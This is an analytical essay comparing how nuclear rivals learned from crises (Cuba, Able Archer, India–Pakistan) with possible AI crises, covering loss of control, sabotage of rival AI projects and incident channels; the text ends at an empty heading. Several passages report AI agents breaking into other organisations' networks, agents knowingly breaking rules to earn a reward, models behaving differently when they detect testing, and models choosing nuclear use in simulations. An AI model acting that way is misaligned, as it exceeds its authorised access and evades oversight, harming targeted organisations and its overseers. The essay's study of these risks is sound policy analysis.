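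Horowitz (2009), in *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons and International Conflict*, examined whether experience with nuclear weapons changes how states behave. He looked at how often states responded in kind in militarised disputes, in which one state threatens, displays or uses force against another. New nuclear powers were significantly more likely to respond in kind when challenged, and the states they challenged were also more likely to do so. This effect reversed as the years passed.

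We would expect this pattern whether or not states learn to live with the bomb. A country that has had nuclear weapons for thirty years usually has a larger and safer arsenal than it started with, and its rivals have had thirty years to get used to it. Much of the evidence on long experience also has to come from the few countries that built the bomb early. It is therefore hard to use statistics on the age of an arsenal to separate the effects of learning from those of other changes.

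Other studies disagree about whether nuclear weapons affect conflict at all. Bell and Miller (2015), in *Questioning the Effect of Nuclear Weapons on Conflict*, found that two nuclear-armed states are not significantly less likely to fight a war with each other than other pairs of states are. Earlier work had suggested they were 2.7 million times less likely. An estimate that can change this much with the choice of method deserves little confidence. Suh (2022), in *Revisiting the Emboldening Power of Nuclear Weapons*, found that nuclear-armed states are on average no more likely than others to start militarised disputes, and less likely to be involved in them. *Shadow Wars in the Shadow of the Bomb* (2026) attributes the mixed results to studies not counting indirect conflicts. This is plausible because the superpowers did much of their fighting through proxies.

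### India and Pakistan as a second pair of rivals

India and Pakistan are the best available comparison with the superpowers because they have had repeated crises since both tested nuclear weapons in 1998. Leng's later book, *Bargaining and Learning in Recurring Crises* (2000), covers both rivalries and that of Egypt and Israel. The three rivalries produced twelve major crises and seven wars in the quarter-century after the Second World War. None of those wars was between the superpowers, so they were already unusual before they had much nuclear experience to learn from.

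Many scholars expect nuclear rivals to fight more below the nuclear level. If neither side will dare to start a nuclear war, limited fighting becomes safer and therefore more tempting. This idea, known as the stability–instability paradox, makes the peace between the superpowers harder to interpret, because two governments can learn to avoid nuclear war and fight more often as a result.

Bailo and Goldsmith (2021), in *No paradox here?*, tested the idea with a method called synthetic control. To estimate how much India and Pakistan would have fought without nuclear weapons, they built an artificial pair of countries by combining real pairs with a similar history of conflict. Egypt and Israel made up 57 per cent of it, Greece and Turkey 32 per cent, and Nicaragua and Costa Rica most of the rest. They measured conflict on a scale from 0 to 6 and averaged it over five years. Conflict levels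 in the real and artificial pairs moved fairly closely together until 1990, when they think Pakistan acquired the bomb. After that, conflict between India and Pakistan jumped, while the level for the artificial pair hardly changed.

They found no such jump for China and India after 1988. Conflict between North Korea and the United States after 2006 was lower than their method predicted, though they had only four years of data. They therefore doubt that the paradox holds in general. Even the Indian and Pakistani result is less alarming than it looks. Their scale gives every war with at least 1,000 deaths the same score for fatalities, so the five-year average is higher around 1999 than during the much bloodier wars of 1965 and 1971. The insurgency that broke out in Kashmir shortly before 1990 could also have increased the fighting, even without nuclear weapons.

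The individual crises show more about what the two governments learned. In 1999 Pakistani troops occupied heights near Kargil, on the Indian side of the Line of Control that divides Kashmir. More than 1,000 people died in the fighting, but India did not send its forces across the line. Bailo and Goldsmith describe a dispute over why. S. Paul Kapur cites India's army chief at the time, who said the political leaders wanted international support. Sumit Ganguly thinks that a government facing an angry public and an election would not have held back for that reason, and that it feared Pakistan's nuclear weapons. But he inferred this without clear statements from Indian leaders, and Leng saw "no solid evidence" for particular claims about India's restraint. We can't tell whether India's leaders had learned to fear escalation or were adapting to foreign opinion.

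India mobilised its army in the 2001–02 standoff but again stayed on its own side of the line. It was less restrained in February 2019, after a suicide bomber killed 40 Indian paramilitary officers at Pulwama in Kashmir and the militant group Jaish-e-Mohammed claimed the attack. India bombed what it said was one of the group's religious schools, about 160 kilometres from the Pakistani capital. South Asian Voices (2025), an online journal, puts the death toll at 250 to 300, but Pakistan denied such losses, and satellite images taken days later showed the buildings still standing. The day after India's airstrike, Pakistan shot down an Indian fighter. It soon returned the pilot, which helped end the crisis.

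The crisis of May 2025 went further. After gunmen killed 26 people near Pahalgam in Indian-administered Kashmir, India fired missiles at what it described as nine militant sites, some of them in Pakistan's Punjab province, and said it had avoided military targets. Three days later, the two countries were attacking each other's air bases, and one Indian strike hit a base in Rawalpindi, where Pakistan's army has its headquarters. Yusuf and Zeb (2026), in *A Quarter Century of Nuclear South Asia*, count this as the sixth militarised crisis since the 1998 nuclear tests and credit the Trump administration with helping to broker the ceasefire.

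India and Pakistan seem to have learned how to fight below the nuclear threshold more than they have learned restraint. Both still try to signal that their attacks are limited, and they stopped after four days in 2025, so they have learned some caution about how to fight. But the limits have become much looser since 1999, when India would not cross the Line of Control even to recover its own territory. By 2025 it was firing missiles at air bases deep inside Pakistan.

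South Asian Voices, in its comparison of the 2019 and 2025 crises, explains how India and Pakistan can both conclude that force worked. Each side tries to win by showing resolve, which makes the crisis more dangerous. The same display also helps end the crisis, because each side can back down once it believes it has sufficiently prevailed. The two governments had already drawn incompatible lessons of this kind from the 2001–02 crisis. India's growing use of force also resembles what Leng found, since Indian leaders take each new militant attack as a sign that their last response was too weak. The comparison with Leng is loose, because his hypotheses concerned states of roughly equal strength, and Bailo and Goldsmith put Pakistan's capabilities at less than 20 per cent of India's.

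The evidence on Pakistan also points to simple learning. In a book reviewed by Arms Control Wonk, Naeem Salik, a retired officer of the division that manages Pakistan's nuclear weapons, credits his country with better security, export controls and peacetime command. But he concludes that it has not examined whether its nuclear forces serve its larger aims. His criticism is persuasive because he is otherwise a loyal defender of the programme. Ebert and Blarel are harsher, describing "dysfunctional learning" in which Pakistan's military denies that its efforts to change the status quo have failed, partly because hostility to India brings political benefits.

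Circumstances and luck have played a part here too. India could strike deeper in 2025 partly because it had better missiles and drones than in 1999, and both sides could expect Washington to step in. In March 2022 India accidentally fired an unarmed cruise missile into Pakistan. Nobody died, and Pakistan did not retaliate. If the same accident had happened during the fighting of May 2025, Pakistani officers would have had no obvious way to tell it from an attack.

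India and Pakistan differ most clearly from the superpowers in that Kashmir remains unsettled. 9DASHLINE's *Why India-Pakistan crises keep returning* treats their crises as episodes in one long rivalry, and notes that rivalries like France and Germany's usually ended alongside broad political and economic change, not because of a single agreement. Comparing two pairs of rivals can't prove that a territorial settlement matters more than learning, especially when one pair shares a border and has militant groups operating across it. But Trachtenberg's explanation predicts that crises will continue while the main dispute stays open, and India and Pakistan's have continued through more than 25 years of nuclear experience.

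## What makes a crisis survivable and instructive

More crises do not by themselves make a rivalry safer, as India and Pakistan show. What rivals can learn depends partly on the kind of crisis they have. A minor incident may frighten nobody, while a nuclear war might leave neither government able to use what it had learned.

### Five conditions

A survivable crisis is a confrontation grave enough to change beliefs and mild enough to leave both sides able to act on what they learned. To teach rivals anything useful about each other, it should meet five conditions:

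1. It alarms leaders or officials enough to make them revise something they believed.
2. It leaves both governments standing, with people and institutions that can carry out changes.
3. Both sides realise at the time that they are in a dangerous confrontation.
4. Both can find out what caused it.
5. They have time to review it and change something before the next one.

The Cuban missile crisis met all five conditions, though it met the fourth only in part because some of the worst dangers stayed secret for decades. Both leaders were frightened, and both governments survived. Kennedy announced the quarantine on television, so neither side could miss the confrontation, and the photographs of the missile sites made the cause plain. The two governments then had ten months to get the hotline working before anything comparable happened.

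Able Archer did not meet the third condition at the time, because American intelligence saw Soviet aircraft on alert but most analysts did not recognise a crisis. The fullest official review came in 1990, less than two years before the Soviet Union dissolved.

The first two conditions are hard to satisfy together because the events that frighten leaders most are usually the ones most likely to destroy them. The question for AI is whether any likely crisis would be frightening enough without being fatal.

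### AI agents in other people's networks

An AI agent is a system that carries out a task over many steps with little supervision. If one broke into a rival's military network, the rival might not notice the intrusion. If it did notice, it would have to decide whether it was facing espionage, preparation for an attack or an accident. Rendall and colleagues warn that a government could enter a confrontation without knowing that hackers had already compromised its systems.

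Two real incidents show how such a crisis might go. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the first. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude AI models, detected suspicious activity. It investigated, disrupted the campaign and published its findings in November. According to SecureWorld's *Anthropic* (2025), the attackers used Claude to automate 80 to 90 per cent of the work of breaking in. They targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government bodies. Anthropic said with "high confidence" that a Chinese state-sponsored group was responsible.

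The spying campaign did limited damage and left time for review, but it was probably not grave enough to teach either government much about avoiding war. States spy on each other all the time, and automation does not make spying look like the start of a war. The cause is also not fully settled, because a private American company made the attribution and Beijing has no obligation to accept it. Anthropic learned the most clearly, taking steps to detect and counter this kind of abuse, but this was simple learning by a company. It taught Washington and Beijing little about each other's intentions.

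The second incident was an accident. In 2026, agents run by OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI published a technical report that August, and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published an independent investigation.

Rendall and colleagues cite both reports as evidence that AI systems already knowingly break rules in pursuit of a reward. But the incident was manageable between two companies. Both survived, and OpenAI and an outside organisation had time to review it.

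No rival government was involved. If the agents had broken into a Chinese ministry instead, Beijing might have discovered the attack before anyone in Washington knew enough to call it an accident. Washington could explain through the new incident channel only once somebody there knew what had happened.

Even a prompt explanation might not be enough. In a 2023 discussion of AI in nuclear command, cited in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), Meserole warned that if a country's military AI caused an accident and the other side took it for aggression, calming the situation would be exceedingly difficult. The paper adds that trust suffers when a government can neither explain a failure convincingly nor guarantee that it won't happen again. In 1962, Washington could at least say that the U-2 over Siberia had lost its way. If a government said that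 its AI agents had broken its own rules to earn a reward, the explanation might sound like a lie even if it were true.

### Machine advice in a military crisis

Writing for Brookings, Michael O'Hanlon considers how three Cold War crises might have gone if AI systems trained on the doctrines of the time had made the decisions. In October 1962, sensors could not rule out nuclear warheads in Cuba, so a system following doctrine might have chosen to destroy the missile sites before they were ready. O'Hanlon partly credits Kennedy's experience of combat and the Bay of Pigs for his restraint. In September 1983, a system in Petrov's place might have interpreted a warning of five missiles as an attempt to kill the Soviet leadership. During Able Archer, an AI system would probably have recommended at least an American nuclear alert.

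These are thought experiments, and O'Hanlon accepts that a very good system might have advised restraint. He also gives Petrov too much credit. If Miles is right, the General Staff accepted Petrov's conclusion, so it would have had to accept the machine's conclusion too.

AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) argues that worries about AI starting a nuclear war are misplaced. It discusses a King's College London study in which language models used nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of simulated crises, but doubts that any leader would let a machine make that decision or blindly follow its advice. On this view, Biden and Xi found it easy to agree in 2024 that humans should control the decision to launch because neither would have considered giving it up.

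According to AI Frontiers, the more realistic danger is that people will decide badly because they have poor information and too little time. Nuclear command systems have traditionally given leaders 15 to 30 minutes to check a warning and respond. Gliding hypersonic weapons that use AI to manoeuvre around sensors could cut this to less than ten minutes. Leaders under stress also tend to settle on the first ideas they hear. Many of the most dangerous options in the Cuban missile crisis came up in its early days, and Kennedy's advisers had time to discard them.

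This seems right about the launch order itself, but AI can influence a decision well before a president makes it, for example by choosing which of a thousand satellite images an analyst sees first. O'Hanlon's worry therefore applies to advice as well as to launch authority.

A crisis that machine advice made worse would easily be serious enough to teach a lesson, and both sides would notice it if forces moved, but it might not stay limited. The cause would also be hard to find, because a government that attacked on bad advice might never learn whether its rival had been preparing to attack. Software can record all the data it receives and the advice it gives, which would help investigators at home. But few governments would show that record to a rival, so only one side might learn the lesson.

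### Sabotage and strikes against a rival's AI project

A government might also start a crisis on purpose to stop its rival from getting too far ahead. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect a standoff they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, in which no country completes a superintelligence project because its rivals would disable it first. Those rivals could use covert sabotage or open cyberattacks, with physical strikes as a last resort.

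*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) explains why a rival might take this risk. People who want the United States to race assume that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, which would have to include the ability to defeat a rival's nuclear deterrent. If Beijing believed this too, it would see an American project as a threat to its survival, and might gamble that a limited attack on data centres or chip factories would not lead to nuclear war.

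Secrecy would not easily solve the problem, because China would keep up if its spies could steal the research and would have more reason to attack if they could not. Katzke and Futerman also cite a war game about such a race in which the lagging countries regularly ended up in direct military conflict. A war game can reveal an incentive that planners had missed, but it can't show how often real leaders would act on it.

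Rendall and colleagues give reasons for doubt. Policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine either country attacking a nuclear-armed rival over activity that looks harmless. Still, the United States risked nuclear war over Cuba, and leaders might do so again if they saw a rival's AI rapidly improving itself.

How much such a crisis could teach depends on the method of attack. Covert sabotage would probably stay limited, but the victim might mistake it for an ordinary software fault and learn nothing, or blame the wrong country. A missile strike would be obvious and might start a war. An open cyberattack comes closest to meeting the five conditions, because the victim would know who had attacked and why, and both sides would have a chance to negotiate while engineers repaired the damage. The need for openness is a problem for MAIM, because a saboteur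 who stays hidden to avoid retaliation also keeps the victim from recognizing the attack as a warning.

Another difficulty, raised in *Against racing to AGI*, is that better surveillance and cyber defences could make sabotage impractical. Deterrence would then rest on threats of missile attack, which the paper argues would be dangerously unstable. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, defend MAIM against its critics, arguing that no superpower would sit by while a rival gained an insurmountable lead. If they are right, Washington and Beijing may face crises of this kind whether or not they adopt MAIM as a policy. They would then benefit from discussing beforehand how each would recognise limited sabotage.

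### When there may be no second try

Learning could end if one country gained a decisive lead or if people lost control of AI. A country that fell permanently behind might fully understand its mistake but be unable to correct it. If people could no longer constrain a superintelligent system, both governments might be unable to correct their mistakes.

Katzke and Futerman argue that the rapid progress needed for a decisive lead also makes losing control of AI more likely. A lead is decisive only if AI improves so quickly that rivals can neither catch up nor intervene. That speed leaves little time to develop methods of control, and methods that worked on earlier systems may fail on much more capable ones. Both the second and fifth conditions would then fail.

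Barnett (2026) argues in *The Closing Window* that it may be impossible to know when AI development will pass a "point of no return", after which governments could no longer restrain it. He recommends preparing early, while this still takes relatively few resources.

The usual reply is that smaller failures will come first and frighten governments into cooperating. For example, an AI system might black out a city or crash a stock market before any system could permanently escape control. People often compare such a warning to Chernobyl, which did change the minds of Soviet leaders. The Hugging Face incident is some evidence for this reply, since people detected and investigated a partial failure.

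But later failures may be harder to see. Rendall and colleagues report that experts disagree about whether people would detect a misaligned system, one with goals its makers did not intend, before it took control. Current systems can often tell when someone is testing them, and sometimes behave differently as a result. California's Senate Bill 53 lists loss of control among the critical safety incidents that advanced AI developers should identify and report. But *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) cautions that early warning shots may be hard to identify, which would undermine laws like this one.

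Governments might also see a warning shot clearly and carry on. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models two powers deciding whether to deploy AGI first. Deployment costs I. With probability π the system is safe and the winner takes a prize worth V. Otherwise, both powers suffer a disaster that costs each of them D. The expected payoffs are:

- Going first: πV − (1 − π)D − I
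- Coming second: −(1 − π)D

Going first is better whenever the value of the prize, V, is greater than I/π. The harm a disaster would do doesn't affect this choice, because a power that waits suffers just as much if its rival's system fails. If I is 10 and π is 50 per cent, each power will want to go first once the prize is worth more than 20, whether the harm would be 100 or 10,000. In a nuclear standoff, by contrast, a government can avoid the disaster by holding back, so learning how bad a war would be gives it a reason to do so.

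The result is worse if each power trusts its own safety work more than its rival's. Suppose each thinks its own system has a 50 per cent chance of being safe and its rival's has a 45 per cent chance. With D at 100, the threshold falls from 20 to 10. If a warning shot then convinces both that the harm from a disaster, D, would be 200, the threshold falls to zero. Each is more eager to go first because it is more afraid of what the other might deploy.

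This warning is useful, but the conclusion depends on what the two powers learn from the accident. In the model, a warning shot changes their beliefs about how bad a disaster would be. A real accident might also make both powers doubt that their systems were safe. If they began with equal confidence in each other's systems and π fell from 50 to 25 per cent, the threshold would double from 20 to 40, so they would wait longer.

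Another assumption of the model is that if one power waits, the other deploys. Katzke and Futerman give an example without this assumption. In it, Washington thinks it has a 10 per cent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build it if Washington doesn't. If Washington considers both outcomes equally bad, it builds. An accident that raised its estimate of the risk of losing control to 25 per cent would reverse the decision. If the same accident made China more cautious and Washington knew it, Washington would also lower its estimate of the chance that China will build, and restraint would become easier still. A warning shot is therefore much more useful if it leads to shared learning.

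*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* also allows that a severe enough accident could lead governments to change the rules. They might make whoever deploys an unsafe system pay a large penalty, or guarantee the loser a share of the prize. Either would reduce the advantage of going first, but two rivals would have to agree on the rules and enforce them.

### Learning over eight crises

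Surviving past crises is weak evidence that anyone learned from them, but learning can make a large difference to the chance of surviving future ones. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose two AI rivals face eight crises, and the first has a 20 per cent chance of ending in a catastrophe from which neither recovers.

| What the crises teach | Risk in the eighth crisis | Chance of surviving all eight |
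|---|---:|---:|
| Each crisis halves the risk of the next | 0.16% | 65% |
| Every second crisis halves the risk | 2.5% | 44% |
| No crisis teaches anything | 20% | 17% |
| Each crisis raises the next risk by a tenth | 39% | 7% |

The last column is again the product of the chances of surviving each crisis, so in the first row it is 0.80 × 0.90 × 0.95 and so on. The second row shows what happens if half the crises fail one of the five conditions, perhaps because one side never notices them or nobody can find the cause. The last row is closer to what Leng found, where states that did badly in one crisis became more coercive in the next.

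More crises would barely change the first row, because the later risks are so small, but the chance of survival in the third row would keep falling towards zero. Even the rivals who learn from every crisis have a 35 per cent chance of catastrophe, and 20 points of that come from the first crisis, before they have learned anything. If their initial risk were 10 per cent instead of 20, their chance of surviving all eight crises would rise from 65 to 81 per cent.

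## Visible nuclear destruction and disputed AI danger

Two rivals can make their first crisis less dangerous only if they take the danger seriously before the crisis happens, and some dangers are easier to take seriously than others. Legibility of danger means how far both rivals can see a danger, measure it and read it in the same way. Three questions test for it:

1. Can people see the harm?
2. Can they measure it?
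3. Do both rivals accept the same basic facts about it?

The last question is about facts, not policy. Two governments can agree that one bomb destroys a city and still disagree about how many to build.

### Measuring the damage in Japan

People in Hiroshima could see that their city was gone, but they did not know what had destroyed it. According to the U.S. Strategic Bombing Survey's *The Effects of Atomic Bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki*, even the Japanese government did not know that the bomb worked on a new principle until President Truman announced it.

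The U.S. Strategic Bombing Survey was an official body that had been studying the effects of bombing on Germany. From October to December 1945, it had more than 110 engineers, doctors, economists and other specialists at work in each of the two atomic-bombed cities, Hiroshima and Nagasaki. The flash had charred exposed surfaces but left unburnt outlines wherever something blocked the heat. Japanese and Allied scientists traced the edges of these outlines back into the air to work out the height and width of the fireball. The investigators also compared the two attacks with the most destructive conventional raid of the war.

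| | Hiroshima | Nagasaki | Tokyo, 9 March 1945 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Aircraft | 1 | 1 | 279 |
| Square miles destroyed | 4.7 | 1.8 | 15.8 |
| Killed and missing | 70,000–80,000 | 35,000–40,000 | 83,600 |
| Deaths per square mile destroyed | 15,000 | 20,000 | 5,300 |

By one estimate, the Americans would have needed 210 B-29 bombers with ordinary bombs to match the damage the atomic bomb did to Hiroshima, and 120 to match the damage to Nagasaki. Later estimates of the deaths are considerably higher, but they don't change the basic finding that one aircraft could now do as much damage as a large fleet.

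Paul Nitze, who helped to run the U.S. Strategic Bombing Survey, wrote in a passage quoted by Arms Control Wonk that its task was to "put calipers on the problem". He wanted Americans to understand the bomb's limits as well as its power. A few hundred people in tunnel shelters at Nagasaki had survived, some of them close to ground zero. But Manhattan in the daytime held about four times as many people per square mile as the centre of Hiroshima had. The Survey kept its conclusions about American cities apart from its measurements because the conclusions had "a different sort of validity". It recommended shelters, dispersed industry and forces that could survive a surprise attack, and added that the surest way to avoid destruction was to avoid war.

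### What Brodie and Borden disagreed about

These recommendations fit very different policies. In 1946, Brodie and Borden agreed about much of what the bomb could do but drew opposite conclusions from it.

Brodie (1946), in *Implications for Military Policy*, argued that the atomic bomb mainly changed how fast a city could be destroyed, since ordinary bombs could destroy one just as thoroughly. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that designed the bomb, called it a weapon for aggressors. Brodie replied that this was true only if the aggressor did not have to fear retaliation. If it did, even the winner would suffer far more destruction than any defeated country in history, and no victory would be worth that. A good chance of retaliation would be enough to deter an attack, so Brodie concluded that the United States should first make sure it could strike back.

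In November 1944, Borden watched a German V-2 streak past his bomber on its way to London, and he became convinced that such weapons would one day cross the Atlantic. He thought atomic war was inevitable unless the world formed a single government. According to Kirkus Reviews (1946), his book *There Will Be No Time* mainly argued that cities and industries no longer mattered much in war, but the enemy's weapons did.

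Both men wanted American forces that could survive a surprise attack. They disagreed about whether fear of retaliation would deter an enemy, and about what each side would target if deterrence failed. They could not settle either question from the example of Hiroshima, because Japan had no atomic bombs with which to retaliate.

Borden's view was influential. From 1949 to 1953 he ran the staff of the congressional committee on atomic energy and pressed for many more atomic weapons and the hydrogen bomb. War on the Rocks' *Was There a Nuclear Revolution?* asks whether Cold War scholars accepted Brodie's ideas too easily when policymakers did not. The question is fair, so we should not assume that a government that sees a danger clearly will respond with restraint.

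### Castle Bravo and Malenkov's retraction

The investigators had found little lingering radioactivity in the two Japanese cities, where the bombs exploded high in the air, but they warned that an explosion at ground level might be different. On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, code-named Castle Bravo, on a reef at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands. The explosion was about two and a half times as powerful as the bomb's designers had expected. It threw up radioactive coral dust, which fell on inhabited islands and on a Japanese fishing boat outside the declared danger zone. The boat's 23 crew members fell ill, and one died that September.

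Fallout is invisible once it has spread, but it leaves traces far from the test site. In *Experiment in Annihilation*, Laurents (1954) listed fogged photographic film and radioactive rain among the warning signs from earlier tests. The author used the pseudonym Jules Laurents for fear of McCarthyism, so perhaps the danger was hard to discuss openly in the United States even though it could be detected.

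Soviet scientists could also look for traces of the test themselves, so Moscow did not have to trust what Washington said about it. On their first flights over Soviet territory, they found no increase in radioactivity up to 20 March, apparently because the cloud had passed to the south. They then sent aircraft back and forth between Beijing and Canton to sample the air closer to the equator.

On 12 March, before he could have learned much from those flights, the Soviet premier, Georgy Malenkov, said that a third world war would mean the destruction of world civilisation. TIME's *THE COLD WAR* reported that this was new to Russians, whose leaders had told them for years that a new war would destroy only capitalism. By the end of April, Malenkov had returned to the official line. When his colleagues removed him early in 1955, the party condemned his remark as a theoretical mistake that did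 political harm. It said such talk made people passive and so helped the imperialists, who hoped to frighten them with atomic weapons.

We can't conclude from this that his colleagues doubted the danger, because Holloway's evidence suggests that by then they privately thought nuclear war unacceptable. That same spring, Igor Kurchatov, the scientific head of the Soviet bomb project, and several other physicists drafted an article warning that a nuclear war could end life on Earth, but the leadership did not publish it. The leadership also had reason not to sound afraid. Smirnov and Zubok note that the Soviet army was still waiting for its first atomic weapons when Stalin died in March 1953, and a government so far behind its rival might expect any talk of mutual destruction to sound like weakness.

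Moscow admitted the nuclear danger in the Soviet press in March 1954, then denied it in April. The American and Soviet governments were interpreting the same physical evidence in much the same way, but neither could be sure of this until their leaders met at Geneva in 1955.

### Nuclear winter as a danger known from models

In December 1983, a month after Able Archer, Richard Turco, the astronomer Carl Sagan and three colleagues published a study in *Science* of a harm that nobody had seen. They calculated that smoke from burning cities would rise high enough to block much of the sunlight for weeks or months. Temperatures on land could fall below freezing even in summer, and crops would fail in countries that no bomb had hit. In Moscow, Vladimir Aleksandrov and Georgiy Stenchikov reached similar results with an American climate model. In 1986 the American scientists Starley Thompson and Stephen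 Schneider calculated a much milder cooling, and specialists still argue about how much smoke would rise.

Gorbachev said that these studies had encouraged him to act. Their influence is hard to judge because he said so long afterwards and had many other reasons. Still, they provide the best nuclear example of a danger that scientists on both sides took seriously although nobody could observe it. It helped that both sides accepted the same physics and could compare the models with the effects of volcanic eruptions and forest fires.

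### What people can see and measure in AI

Some AI harms, such as fraud with cloned voices, are easy to see. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) reviewed the evidence on the most capable general-purpose systems in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, with contributions from over 100 experts. They separate risks that have already caused documented harm from uncertain ones that could be severe. They say policymakers face an "evidence dilemma" because AI improves quickly while evidence about its risks emerges slowly.

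Loss of control is the hardest of these risks to assess. According to the AI Governance Tracker, a website that summarises such documents, the report finds that current systems lack the abilities needed for a full loss of control but are improving in relevant areas. Models can often distinguish a test from real use, so a dangerous ability may also go unnoticed before release. Nuclear engineers did not have this problem, because a bomb's yield is the same whether or not anyone measures it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), published in July, still lists assessing loss-of-control risk among the subjects that need research.

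No one has measured the risk from AI, so people often cite surveys. In 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. Some estimated the chance that advances in AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, and their median answer was 5 per cent. Others estimated the chance of the same outcome resulting from people's inability to control AI, and their median was 10 per cent. But an outcome caused by loss of control can't be more likely than the same outcome from any AI-related cause. This inconsistency makes the survey poor evidence of how large the risk is, though it is good evidence that many researchers are worried.

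Discussion does not seem to bring the estimates much closer. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute convened specialists and superforecasters, who have an unusually good record of predicting world events. The AI specialists' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 3 per cent, and the superforecasters' was about 0.4 per cent. The participants had months to exchange arguments, but the gap barely narrowed. In a later project, the institute asked worried and sceptical forecasters what they might see by 2030 that would change their minds. They estimated that even the most informative event would close only a small part of the gap between them.

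### Normal technology or something else

Many of the sceptics offer their own account of what AI is. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, compare it to electricity and the internet, which transformed societies without becoming anything like a separate species. They use the comparison to describe current AI, predict its foreseeable future and recommend how to treat it. They expect AI to take decades to change the economy because people and organisations adopt new methods slowly, and they think this leaves time to handle accidents as societies have with other machines. They consider a catastrophe caused by runaway superintelligence speculative, and think that drastic measures against it could themselves do harm.

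A reply on the forum LessWrong, *ai is not normal technology*, objects that gradual early effects do not show that AI resembles past technologies. It then argues that because AI is not normal, the United States must keep control of AI's direction and not slow its own defences while its adversaries speed up their attacks. This resembles Borden's reasoning in 1946, in which fear of the danger also became a reason to race.

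Both camps can agree on some of the evidence. The contributors to the 2026 safety report include Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, who have warned that AI could end humanity, as well as Narayanan and Kapoor. The Chinese scientists Andrew Yao and Yi Zeng also contributed. Contributors need not endorse every line, but people with such different views were at least able to work on a common summary.

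### Why hacking is easier to judge

AI's ability to break into computers is easier to demonstrate than its other dangers. An evaluator can build a copy of a company's network, hide a file in it and see whether an AI agent retrieves it. The result does not depend on anyone's theory of intelligence, and a Chinese laboratory could repeat the test. In December 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute reported that models completed apprentice-level cyber tasks about half the time, up from roughly one in ten in early 2024. Models have improved since then. The espionage campaign that Anthropic described and the break-in at Hugging Face showed that AI agents could also break into the computers of real organisations.

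These tests measure ability, but the harm depends on who uses that ability. An agent that finds a flaw in a bank's software may help the bank repair it or a thief exploit it. Victims of a cyberattack may also not know who attacked them. Brodie thought it inconceivable that a country could suffer an atomic attack without knowing who had launched it, and much of deterrence has relied on that assumption. Two governments can agree on every technical detail of a cyberattack and still disagree about who was responsible.

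### How Washington and Beijing describe the danger

The two governments entered 2026 with different official accounts of AI. The American plan of July 2025, *Winning the Race*, treated falling behind as the main danger. It also directed officials to test advanced models for national security risks, including help with cyberattacks and with biological or chemical weapons. China's AI safety framework of September 2025 also covered misuse in cyberattacks, but it was more explicit about the gravest danger, listing the prevention of loss of control among its principles.

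Official documents are weak evidence of what leaders believe, as Malenkov's retraction showed. China may write about loss of control over AI because its leaders fear it, want a larger say in international rules, or value control in general. American officials may avoid the subject because they doubt the danger or don't want to burden American companies.

In September 2026 Washington and Beijing agreed that military decisions involving AI should include humans and that they would set up the incident channel. But the Trump administration often calls AI "super intelligence," and Beijing cannot tell from that term which dangers Washington has in mind.

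### Does a disputed danger prevent learning?

One argument that disagreement about AI's dangers makes restraint harder is that governments rarely give up an advantage to avoid a harm they doubt. When experts disagree, an official can usually find a respected one who supports what he already wanted to do. Warnings from a rival also carry little weight. If Washington, which is ahead, told Beijing that AI was too dangerous to rush, Beijing could easily take this as an attempt to keep it behind.

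How much an AI accident would change rival governments' views depends on how clear the evidence is. Suppose one government thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that advanced AI will escape human control, and its rival thinks there is a 20 per cent chance. An ambiguous accident, twice as likely to happen if the danger is real, would raise these figures to about 2 and 33 per cent. The sceptical government would have almost no reason to change its policy. An accident that was 100 times as likely if the danger is real would raise them to about 50 and 96 per cent. The two would still disagree, but neither could ignore the danger. Hiroshima was evidence of this stronger kind about what a bomb could do to a city, while the evidence so far about loss of control over AI has been closer to the ambiguous kind.

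People disputed the nuclear danger too, and the Soviet leadership disowned Malenkov's warning, but the two governments still signed agreements later. Most of that dispute, though, was about whether anyone could win a nuclear war and whether it was wise to say publicly that no one could. Few people in either government doubted what a hydrogen bomb would do to Moscow or New York. Nuclear winter is a better example of a disputed danger, because scientists disagreed about the harm itself. If Gorbachev is right about its influence, a leader can learn from a danger that experts still dispute. However, he already wanted to cut nuclear weapons, and a leader who wanted more of them could have preferred the milder forecasts.

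Another objection is that incidents are making the danger of AI plainer. This seems true of hacking but is less clear for loss of control, since people can interpret the same incident in different ways. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a worried expert could see an early form of behaviour that might one day be impossible to stop. Someone who shares Narayanan and Kapoor's view could see a security failure that engineers detected and contained, as they do with other software. Both readings fit the facts, and more incidents like that one would probably strengthen each side's existing view.

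The most convincing objection is that rivals can agree on procedures without agreeing about the danger. Washington and Moscow never settled whether a nuclear war could be won, but their navies agreed to keep their ships apart. China and the United States could likewise use the incident channel while holding different theories of superintelligence, as long as each would rather hear about an accident than guess what happened.

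Such procedures need some agreement about what counts as an accident. The 1971 agreement on nuclear accidents could refer to events that officers in both countries would recognise, such as a possible detonation or unidentified objects on a warning system. An "AI incident" could mean anything from a chatbot's bad advice to an agent inside a military network. The two governments could start with unauthorised intrusions, which both can detect and record. A duty to report signs that a system is escaping control would be much harder to apply, because even its developers may disagree about whether they have seen one.

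### Benefits in the same system, and systems that do not exist yet

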